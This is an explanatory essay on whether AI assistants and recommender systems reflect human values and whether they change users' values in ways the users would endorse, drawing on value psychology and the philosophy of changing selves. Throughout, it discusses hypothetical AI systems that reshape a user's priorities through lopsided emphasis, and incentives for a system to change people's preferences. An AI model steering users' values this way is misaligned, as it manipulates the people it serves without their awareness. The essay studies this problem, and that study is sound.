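# Do advanced AI systems reflect human values, and do they shape people in ways people want?

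## The two questions and the terms they use

More than a billion people use AI systems to get explanations, advice and help with writing, and other AI systems choose the posts and videos in their feeds. The output of both kinds favours some priorities over others. A reply about moving abroad for work can focus on salary or on ageing parents, and a feed can show quarrels or recipes. People who see this output every day may come to think, want or act differently. People also influence the systems, because developers build them from what people have written, rated and clicked on.

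The question of *reflection* is whether a system's behaviour expresses values that people hold, and which people hold them. The question of *shaping* is whether using the system changes people, and whether they would want that change. A researcher can study reflection without observing users, for instance by giving a model survey questions and comparing its answers with the public's. Studying shaping requires observing people over time and finding out how they themselves judge what happened to them.

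A system expresses a value, such as achievement or tradition, if its output gives that value weight. Neither question depends on whether anything in the system cares about that value.

Computer scientists mostly discuss this subject as "value alignment". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 articles and found that their definitions of the term, when they gave one, were "diverse and often shallow". Some define it as matching a system's objective function (the numerical score it is built to maximise) to a person's goals, and others as agreement between values and the norms that govern a group. The reviewers propose treating alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, and they remark in passing that the actions of AI agents may shape the development of human values as well as carry them out. Their literature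 search ended in November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so it included little work on mass use. But the remark complicates the idea of alignment as a match, because if people's values change in response to the system, a developer can achieve the match partly by changing those values.

### One decision, five terms

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) begins with an ordinary dilemma. Someone, here called Ana, has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, but Ana's partner would rather stay. Ana asks a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) what to consider.

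A **value** is a general guiding priority that a person applies across many situations. Ana cares about getting ahead and about the people close to her. She had both concerns before the job offer, and she will still have them when she decides whether to work through a holiday. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, adds that people are rarely aware of their values until a choice sets two of them against each other, as the job offer does. Ana's *value priorities* are how much weight she gives each value relative to the others at a given time.

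A **preference** is a ranking of particular options. Today Ana ranks staying above moving. If the new employer let her work from home three weeks in four, her ranking might change even though her values stayed the same.

An **attitude** is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular issue, person or thing. Ana may distrust the company, or think well of long-distance relationships. Steinert (2023) reports in *Psychology and Value* that values matter more than attitudes to people's sense of who they are. People also treat their values as reasons and cite them to justify what they did.

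**Behaviour** is what Ana does, in this case signing the contract. It is the easiest of the five things to record and the hardest to interpret. She may have signed because her ambition outweighed her other concerns, because her partner changed their mind, or because she misread the salary.

**Endorsement** is a person's approval, on reflection, of holding a value or of having come to hold it. A year later Ana looks back. She might be glad to have become more ambitious and still resent the way it came about, if she learned that the model had given her four paragraphs on career prospects and one on her partner. (Whether the earlier or the later Ana has the authority to judge is a philosophical problem in its own right.)

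That lopsided reply could contain no false statements and make no recommendation. Rahman and colleagues point out that apparent balance can conceal unequal emphasis, and that a short exchange that changes the relative importance of the considerations has already changed what guides the decision. The five terms matter when interpreting evidence about such effects. An experiment that changes people's attitudes to one policy does not show that their values changed, and a change in clicks is even weaker evidence of that.

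### Schwartz's circle of values

Researchers have to measure values to detect a change in them. The most widely used method comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory identifies ten basic values and sorts them into four broader groups.

| Higher-order group | Basic values | Half of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Personal |
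| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status, and control over people and resources) | Personal |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of acts that upset others or break norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Social |

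The tenth value, hedonism, means pleasure for oneself. It lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement, in the personal half.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with values that one act can serve together placed near each other and values that tend to conflict placed on opposite sides. Defying an authority, for example, expresses both self-direction and stimulation, which are adjacent, but violates conformity, which is across from them. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Ana's dilemma is an example of the second opposition, since it sets achievement (self-enhancement) against benevolence (self-transcendence). Schwartz notes that people do pursue opposing values, but through different acts at different times. The circle also divides into a personal half, whose values govern how someone pursues their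 own interests, and a social half, whose values govern how they relate to other people and affect them.

The borders between the values are partly a matter of convenience, like those between colours on a colour wheel. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values, and they gave a good reason for doing so. In earlier data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people's concern for the security of society strongly predicted whether they thought immigration had bad consequences, while their concern for their own safety did not predict it at all, a difference that a single score for "security" would have hidden.

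The team's questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item is one sentence describing a person's goals or wishes, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The team gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries. The nineteen values were statistically distinguishable, and their order around the circle largely matched the prediction. Almost two thirds of the respondents were university students, and all the samples were convenience samples. Such samples are acceptable for testing how values relate to one another but would be useless for ranking countries, which the team did not try to do.

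Rahman and colleagues, who use a revised form of this questionnaire, count all of openness to change and self-enhancement as "personal focus" and all of conservation and self-transcendence as "social focus". The 2012 theory places personal security in the personal half, although it is a conservation value. On the coarser scoring, someone who becomes more worried about their own safety therefore moves towards the *social* side, which will matter for later experiments.

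People's overall ranking of their values usually takes years to change. Steinert describes research on people who migrated from Poland to Britain and whose values adapted to the new country. Their values shifted more than those of police recruits during training or students during their degrees, whom the same researchers also studied. After the attacks of September 11, Finnish students briefly gave more weight to self-protective values such as security and less to openness. In both long-term and short-term changes, when one value gains importance, the values next to it on the circle tend to gain too, while those opposite tend to lose importance.

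Experimenters can produce such shifts deliberately. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that shifted people's reported priorities by small to medium amounts, and one half-hour exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. Those experiments were designed to change values, for example by asking people to analyse their reasons for holding a particular value. An assistant helping someone with a job decision does not target their values so directly. A questionnaire completed minutes after a conversation cannot by itself distinguish a temporary change of emphasis from a lasting change in the person.

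### Where a system's leanings come from

A language model gets its dispositions in stages. Developers first train it on a large share of everything people have written, adjusting its many numerical weights so that it predicts the next fragment of text better. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a sales pitch equally well, and it reflects the leanings of whoever wrote most of the text.

The next stage is human feedback training, which adjusts the model to produce answers people rate highly. In the standard version, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then tune the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. Many developers also write a document of principles for how the model should behave, and people or another model grade draft answers against it. Anthropic, which makes the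 Claude models, calls its document a constitution.

A different group of people influences the model at each stage of training. If the reply Ana got dwelt on her career, the cause might be the abundance of career advice online, raters who liked upbeat answers, or a principle about respecting the user's ambitions, and she can't tell which.

A recommender system is a learned system that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. It estimates how likely the user is to click on each candidate item, or to watch it to the end, and puts the most likely ones at the top. Suppose it estimates an 8 per cent chance that Ana will click on a video about negotiating a salary and a 5 per cent chance for one about keeping up old friendships. She sees the salary video first. If she clicks, the click goes into the data for the next round of training, and the system shows her more videos like that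 one. The log records her behaviour but not whether she endorses it, so a video she was glad to find and one she regretted watching look the same in the data. Some platforms also collect survey answers and "not interested" clicks, but they have much less of this data than of ordinary clicks and viewing time.

The number of people who use these systems has grown fast. In late February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users, and at the end of July it announced more than a billion active users, as CTV News reported. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives a weekly figure of 1.2 billion, a third more than in February. These are the company's own counts, and they include both people who ask for a recipe and people who talk through a divorce. With this many users, even small effects deserve attention. If using ChatGPT changed the view of one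 weekly user in a hundred on some question, that would be 12 million people, and an experiment with two hundred participants would almost certainly fail to detect the effect.

### Why agreement does not settle the matter

A system that expresses people's values well can still harm those values. For example, an assistant might consistently express one view on a disputed moral question, and 60 of its 100 users might share that view. If 20 more adopt it over the next year, measured agreement between the assistant and its users rises from 60 to 80 per cent, although the assistant has not changed.

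The agreement score rose because the dissenting minority shrank by half, but someone who tracked only the score would report that the assistant had become more representative. The assistant had sided with the majority from the first day. Even a score of 100 per cent could mean either that developers fitted the system to its users or that users adopted the system's views.

The figures do not show that the assistant caused the change, either. Suppose that among 100 similar people who never used it, agreement with the same view rose from 60 to 75 per cent over the year because of a court case in the news. The assistant then accounts for about 5 of the 20 converts, but this is only an average effect, and we cannot tell from the comparison which five they are. This complicates the last step, asking the converts whether they approve of how they changed their minds, because most of them would be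 answering about the court case.

A system can also fail to reflect its users' values without changing those users in ways they don't want. It can express priorities foreign to them and leave them unchanged. Rahman and colleagues state explicitly that a skew in a model's output does not establish that users adopt it. A system can also present someone with an unfamiliar view that they are later glad to have encountered. Survey audits that compare models with national populations are therefore valuable for studying whether models reflect human values, but whatever their results, they don't establish whether models shape people in ways people want.

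Anthropic, which develops AI systems, treats both questions as unanswered. On 7 May 2026 it published a research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its group for studying AI's effects on society (Anthropic, 2026). On the first question, Anthropic asks what "values" AI systems express (the inverted commas are Anthropic's), how these relate to training, and how to measure a constitution's influence on a model's behaviour once the model is in use. On the second, it compares AI with social media, which changed how people behave, and asks what monitoring would reveal a similar effect. It also asks what happens to a population's beliefs when a large share of its people consult the same few models. Anthropic's summary of the programme on the Institute's front page lists the expressed values of AI systems alongside their effect on human behaviour.

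A company with records of millions of conversations is well placed to study this, but it also has a stake in the answers. The agenda partly addresses that concern by including a question about which tools would let people outside the leading companies study real use. It treats some possible changes as plainly bad, especially people losing their critical thinking by deferring to AI. But its questions about influence mostly concern how to detect and measure it, and none addresses whether the people who changed would approve of the change.

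## Which self decides whether a change was for the better

A teacher, here called Marta, works at a school in the town where she grew up. She runs the Thursday homework club, sings in the choir, and has twice turned down a promotion because it would have meant leaving. Then she begins to consult an AI assistant on every hard decision: whether to hand the club to a colleague, whether to apply to run a department, how to answer a friend who complains that she is never around. Two years later she is deputy head of a larger school an hour away. She used to value community above achievement. Now she values achievement more, and she says her life is better.

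Two years ago, Marta would have been dismayed by this change. If endorsing a change means approving of it on reflection, then whether Marta endorses this one depends on when we ask her. Different philosophers have proposed that the judge should be the earlier self, the later self, an imagined self who knows all the facts, or a weighted combination of selves. Each proposal seems plainly right in some cases and goes wrong in others.

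### The earlier self

The argument for the Marta of two years ago runs like this:

1. The assistant helped to form the values Marta holds now.
2. Nobody should judge an influence by standards which that influence produced.
3. The assistant had no part in the values she held beforehand.
4. So her earlier values should decide.

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) makes the idea persuasive with a story. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask, and his wife may well feel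 that agreeing would betray the man she married.

Parfit distinguishes this case from a promise never to give someone cigarettes. We can refuse a smoker who begs, because addiction clouds judgement, but the middle-aged landowner is thinking clearly. His wife's refusal depends instead on the view that a person survives over time much as a nation does, through connections that come in degrees. For a person, these are mainly memory, character and intention. When they are weak, we may speak of an earlier and a later self, and the later self cannot release her from a promise she made to the earlier one.

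Marta's earlier self has a weaker claim than the young Russian. He foresaw the change, named the ideals he considered essential to him, and asked for protection against his later wishes. Marta never told anyone to ignore her if she gave up the club. People also keep most of their memory and character through two years of ordinary working life.

Parfit later supplied the best counterexample himself. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), he writes that from age 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if his desires later changed. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry mattered less than he had thought. Most people find it hard to believe that he still had a reason to write poems he no longer wished to write. If a person's strongest desire for seventeen years has no authority once it is gone, it is hard to see why Marta's old ranking should have any.

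Parfit thinks people can usually ignore a desire they lost by changing their minds about what is worthwhile, since it rested on a judgement they now reject, unless they regard the change as a corruption. He also discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but foresees that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit argues that the young man cannot give those future values equal weight while believing them worthless, and has to act on the values he now thinks better justified, just as nobody can sincerely say "this is true, but I don't now believe it".

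Under that principle, each Marta should trust her own values, which doesn't help her friend or a researcher decide between them. Parfit sees no general reason to assume either that people grow wiser with experience or that they lose their ideals and their judgement. As an example of such a loss, he remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. The assistant had no part in Marta's earlier values, but that doesn't help much either, because her parents, her colleagues and the town did, and she had no more chance to vet their influence than the assistant's.

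### The later self

Marta today has lived both ways and remembers the first, so she is better placed to compare them than someone who has lived only one way. She is also the one who has to live with the result. Anyone who accepts these premises has a good case for letting her present judgement settle the matter.

Parenthood fits this reasoning best. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes friends who valued an evening out above time with a child, then reversed that order when they became parents. They like their own friends no less than before. Few of us would tell such parents that their childless selves had the better view.

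The standard objection comes from Jon Elster. In *Sour grapes* (published online in 2010), he asks why satisfying people's wants should justify an outcome when the outcome may have shaped those wants. His example is Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we count only preferences, the fox loses nothing by being excluded from the grapes. But it thinks they are sour only because it expects to go without them, so its preference can hardly justify the exclusion. Elster calls preferences *adaptive* when people form them by adjusting what they aspire to to fit what is possible for them.

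Suppose the school had closed Marta's homework club and her friends had moved away, and she had then decided that community was overrated. Her contentment would be like the fox's. But Elster does not condemn every adjustment to circumstances. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) explains that Elster contrasts the fox with people who recognise their limits and deliberately cultivate wants they can satisfy. Colburn finds Elster's attempts to draw that line unsatisfactory. For example, forming unconsciously can't be enough to make a preference like the fox's, because hunger also forms unconsciously. Colburn instead asks whether the process that formed the preference could work only if the preference's true explanation stayed hidden from the person.

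But in the story as first told, Marta gave up the club herself; nobody took it away from her, so the fable does not quite fit. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a worry about nudges that fits better. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option, and one test of whether it is legitimate is whether the people it steered approve of it. Pettigrew, in a paper on nudges, reports their objection that when a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, the person may approve afterwards only because of that change. For example, if an adviser made every client more ambitious, they could all be sincerely thankful because they now valued ambition more.

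Two more of Pettigrew's cases show that later approval can mislead even when nobody else has influenced the person. Deborah has a virus that will probably give her child an aggressive cancer at around forty if she conceives now, but poses no such risk if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and most likely prefer having had that child to any other. Her gladness will be real and well informed, but it seems a poor reason not to wait. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel, and will regret whichever choice she makes. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

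### Asking beforehand

Asking people in advance whether they would approve of a change may not avoid these problems, because they may be unable to answer. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that to choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person needs to estimate how good each outcome would be for them. They can't do this for some outcomes, such as having a first child, because much of the value depends on what the experience is like, and nobody can know that before having it. The experience may also change what they value, in which case they don't know whether to satisfy their current tastes or their future ones.

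One reply is to treat our future values as another unknown and estimate them from what happened to people like us. A teacher could learn, for example, that seven in ten colleagues who became deputy heads were glad they did. Paul objects that a decision based on statistics about other people is not authentically one's own. I'm not sure this objection defeats the approach, since doctors and patients often reason from such figures. But people in such surveys give their answers after their values have changed, which brings back the problem with nudges.

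Marta might have been able to say in advance whether she wanted an adviser that could reorder her priorities, and whether she wanted to be told if it did. But she could not have given an informed verdict on the life she now leads. Nobody offered her that life as a choice, either. She asked about a timetable, then a colleague, then an application form.

### A better-informed self

People often want things because they are mistaken. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. One might conclude that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew the facts, and that, since the earlier and the later Marta are both ignorant of something, a fully informed version of her should decide whether she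 changed for the better.

Peter Railton gave the idea its best-known form in 1986. On his account, a person's good is what he would "want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his situation and made no errors of reasoning. The idealised self acts as an adviser, so what it wants for the actual person can differ from what it wants for itself. A fully informed person has no use for a cinema timetable, for example, but would want his ordinary self to check one before going to the cinema. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly proposed that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational.

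AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a related idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A LessWrong forum post by the user crazy88 and a co-author quotes his definition, which begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The definition covers humanity as a whole and relies on these idealized wishes where they converge. The post points out that Railton was defining what is good for a person, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that only had to be accurate enough to guide the design of a very powerful AI system.

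An informed adviser handles some versions of Marta's story well. She may have turned down promotions because she mistakenly believed that deputy heads never teach, or given up the club because the assistant wrongly told her it made no difference to the pupils' results. In either case, we correct the error and see what she wants.

David Sobel's objections, from a 1994 paper that crazy88 and the co-author summarise, concern cases in which the facts are not enough:

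- People's outlooks change over time, so each person has many idealised selves, one for every moment, and their advice may conflict.
- Some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one can spoil a person's ability to judge another. The adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be quite unlike having lived it.
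- All this living and forgetting might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to near-perfect knowledge might look at the ordinary person's limited existence and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati added two more objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that a person may not care what the adviser wants. For example, an adviser needs empathy to understand how much someone's bluntness hurts friends, but a blunt person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by what such an adviser wants. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate very different lives. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to keep. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives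 would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also thinks her arguments don't rule out a more modest version, in which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. For Marta, that might mean rereading two years of conversations with the assistant and noticing what it emphasized. This version seems to me the most usable, because a real person could do it.

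In the comments under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replied to Sobel that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, and that he does not want that craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. He thinks the right procedure is something more like asking how his *current* values judge future experiences. This avoids the heroin problem but gives authority back to the earlier self. For Sobel's conflicting voices, he recommends Nick Bostrom's suggestion to simulate many versions of the person, developed along different paths, and let them bargain and vote like a parliament, though someone would still have to decide which versions to include.

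### A weighted combination

Pettigrew accepts that no single self has a special claim to authority, and treats a person as something like a committee. In one example, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably make her value conformity more. It would then suit her *very slightly* better than conservation work suits her now.

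If Aneri simply picks the job that will best satisfy whatever values she has at the time, she must join the police, however much it changes her and however small the gain. Pettigrew asks what it would even mean to value something if we were happy to give it up on those terms. Yet if only her present values counted, she could never have good reason to outgrow them. Both considerations are sound, so all her selves should count for something. In symbols, the utility of an outcome (a number for how good it is) becomes

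*U* = *w*₁*U*(past) + *w*₂*U*(present) + *w*₃*U*(future),

where the weights *w* add up to one. Only the utilities are averaged in this way. For beliefs about the world Pettigrew uses the present self's alone, because our present beliefs should already take account of what we used to think and of what we expect to learn.

Suppose Marta's selves rate two lives out of ten, and that she expects to care more about community again in old age.

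| | Life centred on community | Life centred on achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Marta two years ago | 10 | 4 |
| Marta today | 5 | 9 |
| Marta at seventy | 8 | 6 |
| Average with equal weights | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Average with weights of 10, 60 and 30 per cent | 6.4 | 7.6 |

Her old life was better if the weights are equal, but her new life is better if today's Marta gets most of the weight. So the method gives a good answer only if the weights are good, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to them.

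No obvious rule for setting the weights works. We could count how long each self lasts. Parfit imagines giving money for fifty years to save Venice and then losing all interest in the city. If strength and duration both count, he might have to go on paying for the rest of his life, with no present or future wish to do so. Counting duration has another drawback when someone else causes the change, because the longer their influence lasts, the more years of approval it produces. We could instead favour selves whose values are close to the present ones, but then the answer depends on when we ask, which brings back Marta's two verdicts. Using the table also means assuming that a nine from one Marta means the same as a nine from another, a problem Pettigrew's book covers in its own chapter.

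Even so, with weights people have to state how much a former self matters, which the other three standards leave hidden. Developers make the same choice when they set an assistant's training objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight candidate objectives and found flaws in all of them.

### Wanting to want

People have desires about their own desires, called *higher-order* desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made higher-order desires central to the question of which desires are truly a person's own. Gerald Dworkin later based an account of autonomy on this idea, in which autonomous people can reflect on their ordinary preferences and accept or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

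This looks like a way to break the tie. If Marta had long wished she were more ambitious, the change gave her something her earlier self wanted. Pettigrew describes a man named Giang, who values seriousness in all things but wishes he cared a little for frivolity. He knows that spending more time with his friend Gail will shift his tastes towards hers, and that seems a good reason to see her.

But higher-order desires often change together with the desires they are about. Two years ago Marta was glad that she valued community, and now she is glad that she values achievement. Appealing to a third level, what she wants to want to want, only raises the same question again.

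Pettigrew also denies that higher-order desires deserve priority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but not that it is below 30°C has to revise something, but logic alone does not determine what. Similarly, someone whose desires clash with their higher-order desires can revise either. Colburn recounts an example of Marilyn Friedman's in which the higher-order desire seems to be the one to drop. A woman does not want to wash the dishes, but her upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband perfectly, so she wishes she had no such rebellious preferences. Most of us would say her reluctance is more her own than her wish to be rid of it.

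An assistant could have a similar effect without giving orders. If it spent two years praising Marta for "owning her ambition", she might come to want ambition and to approve of wanting it. Researchers who measure reflective approval therefore can't assume that it is independent of the influence they are studying.

### What depends on metaethics

How much Marta's approval matters depends partly on metaethics, the study of what value claims are about. Some philosophers hold that certain lives are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks of them, while others hold that a life is good for a person because of that person's own attitudes.

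If values are objective, Marta's endorsement is evidence about whether her change was for the better. Pettigrew shows how to model her change in that case. Suppose that two years ago she was 80 per cent confident that a life of community is worth 10 and one of achievement 5, and 20 per cent confident of the reverse. Her expected values were 9 for community and 6 for achievement. Now she is only 30 per cent confident of the first view and 70 per cent confident of the reverse, so her expected values are 6.5 and 8.5. Her opinion of what the two lives are worth has changed, but their actual worth has not. Her endorsement deserves about as much trust as the process that changed her opinion, which may have taught her something that justified the change or merely exposed her more often to one side of the case.

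If values depend on attitudes, her endorsement may be what *makes* the change good. Sobel distinguishes desires that track what is good for someone from desires that ground it. He reports that David Enoch uses this distinction against theories of the informed self. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve it. By this reasoning, philosophers who think that desires ground value have no reason to correct those desires.

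Sobel answers that information lets people respond to the option itself rather than to a false picture of it. To find someone's favourite ice cream, we cleanse the palate and vary the order of the flavours, and doing so doesn't assume a right answer apart from what the person likes. I think this reply works for ice cream. It helps less with Marta because trying the option changed her, which is the problem Rosati raised. On an attitude-based view, the earlier and later Marta may each be right about what is good for her at the time. If so, there is no further fact about whether the change was an improvement.

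### Learning what one wants, or coming to want something else

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) narrows the problem by distinguishing kinds of preference change. Some changes come from learning or reflection, as when a person gets new facts, discovers what they enjoy, or thinks harder about what they care about. An AI system can then aim at the person's *informed* preferences. The earlier and later selves don't deeply conflict, because the earlier one would have agreed if she had known what the later one knows. Marta's case may be of this kind if she took a term as acting head of department and found that she loved it.

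They call the rest "genuine" value change. It can come from drift, a deliberate choice to become different, or a transformative experience, and the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that aiming at current preferences gives an AI system a reason to change them, and that averaging a person's preferences over time raises the question of how to weight each moment. They add that such averaging neglects what makes someone a single person with a life to lead rather than a series of moments.

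One can ask whether the earlier Marta would have accepted the change if someone had told her everything the later Marta knows. If she would have, that suggests she learned something, and if not, that she genuinely changed. Her remark that life is better is consistent with either. But if Paul is right, some of what the later Marta knows can't be told to the earlier one, so this test will leave many cases undecided.

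For genuine change, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what a good assistant would do, rather than which self's preferences should win. It would not presume to know what the person values. When a choice is hard because the options are not comparable, it would help the person understand them without pretending that one is best. It would let the person's values grow and change in acceptable ways, including by drift, and it would neither manipulate nor restrict them. On this view, Marta's assistant might have behaved well whether she ended up in the choir or in the deputy head's office. But that judgment depends on which ways of changing are acceptable, and the researchers concede that it is not obvious how to draw that line.

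## Which kinds of influence are legitimate, for one person and for a society

One way to decide whether an influence on Marta was legitimate is to look at how she came to hold her values, rather than at what they are. People already judge elections this way. Someone can loathe the winner and still accept the result because the count was honest and everyone could vote. If the same reasoning works for values, nobody has to decide whether the earlier or the later Marta is right about the choir.

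In *Premise one* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable. What Ammann calls the value change problem rests on this premise and two others: some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can affect how people's values change. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

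Ammann illustrates legitimacy with three people who come to love jazz. One, Daniel, sleeps through part of a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears what his friend hears. Another, Elsa, joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so the outcome can't be what is wrong with Elsa's case. For Ammann, the difference is self-determination, or how far people drive the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it, as Daniel could have done on any evening.

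Finley had no view of jazz until a recommender system began showing them videos about it, and within weeks they were obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but they weren't looking for anything, the company chose the videos for its own commercial reasons, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann puts this case somewhere between the other two, and concedes that self-determination is only the start of an account of legitimate influence. Marta is closer to Finley than to Daniel because, although she chose to ask every question, she never set out to become a different person.

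Daniel could not have known beforehand what loving jazz would be like, which is the difficulty Paul raised about transformative experiences. Daniel didn't need to know, because he had an inkling that there was something to value and he was free to stop. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration* and thinks it is a rational way to acquire values.

The duty not to prevent legitimate change is easy to overlook. Suppose George asks an assistant to suggest a hobby, and it suggests only hobbies that suit his existing tastes. He will be satisfied, but he will probably never find out that he could have loved something else. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that explicit measures of what we value narrow our attention. Once a school reports grades, for example, teachers and pupils pay less attention to curiosity, which grades don't capture, and become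 less likely to notice that anything is missing. An assistant that faithfully served what Marta wanted two years ago could have done her this kind of harm.

### Would she have resisted?

The philosopher John Christman proposed a more exact test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets it out, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

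1. they did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
2. factors that inhibit self-reflection do not account for this lack of resistance;
3. their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Marta did not attend to the process, so we have to imagine how she would have reacted if someone had shown her, in the third month, that nearly every reply began with her career. Her ambition is her own unless she would have objected, and her being pleased today does not change that. The test still relies on Marta's judgment at a particular time, while she was changing, but she only has to judge what was happening to her, not which life is better.

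Christman looks at how a person's desires formed because the person's present state can mislead. Conditioning can leave someone with desires that fit together perfectly, and even a whole life can be "coherently" manipulated. Robert Young's simpler proposal counts a desire as autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman rejects this for the same reason, since someone conditioned strongly enough would still identify with the desire. So if Marta read a full account of the assistant's habits and said she didn't mind, that would be some evidence in the assistant's favour, but not proof.

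In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman admits two problems. What someone *would* have done can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as whether Marta was tired that day. People can also love a result but hate the process, as when a pianist loves playing but detests the way a crotchety teacher taught it. That pianist did resist, yet it would be odd to say their love of the piano is not really theirs. In a 2009 version, Christman asks whether a person who reflected on how a trait arose would feel alienated from it and unable to fit it into an acceptable story of their life. The pianist passes that test easily. But the test also gives more authority to the later self, and an influence that changed Marta's values may also have changed which stories she finds acceptable.

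*Beyond History* discusses Mele's point that full autonomy covers continuing to hold an attitude as well as acquiring it. For example, someone may take up running for good reasons and later be unable to stop.

### Preferences about one's own change

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. They do not say exactly where the boundaries lie, and call for a new field, "Preference Science", to work on the question. Their most useful contribution is the *preference-change preference*, a preference about how one comes to want something. It adds to the higher-order desires that Frankfurt discussed, which concern which wants to have. Marta may have wanted to become more ambitious, but not through flattery.

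On this view, the boundary can differ from person to person. One patient may welcome hypnosis to stop smoking, while another may find the idea repellent. Christman similarly writes that, for any method that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form their choices that way. Franklin and colleagues note that even the demand for calm, informed reflection is a preference about method, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

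They still think people have strong reason to want methods that are not manipulative, serve the person's interests and help with the person's own goals. They also cite the draft of the EU's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. That wording might not have covered a subliminal technique that made Marta happily ambitious, even if she had a firm preference against it. But years of consulting an assistant can change people's preferences about method, just as they can change other higher-order desires.

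### A teacher, an advertisement, a therapist and an assistant

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses or damages reasoning, often by staying hidden. A second group sees it as trickery that leads a person into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. A third sees it as pressure short of coercion. Each account leaves out some cases of manipulation. For example, nagging and guilt trips are not hidden, and peer pressure need not involve a trick.

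Together with Ammann's and Christman's tests, these proposals suggest four criteria for legitimate influence: the person is aware of it, has reasons they can assess, can resist it, and can reverse its effect later.

| Influence | Aware of it? | Reasons to assess? | Able to resist? | Able to reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good teacher | Partly | Few the pupil can judge yet | Barely | Usually, as an adult |
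| Advertisement | Yes | Often none | Yes | Usually |
| Therapist | Yes, and the client asked for it | Some | Yes, though it may be awkward | Often |
| Assistant that selects considerations | Rarely | Only those it mentions | Only after noticing | Only after learning what was missing |

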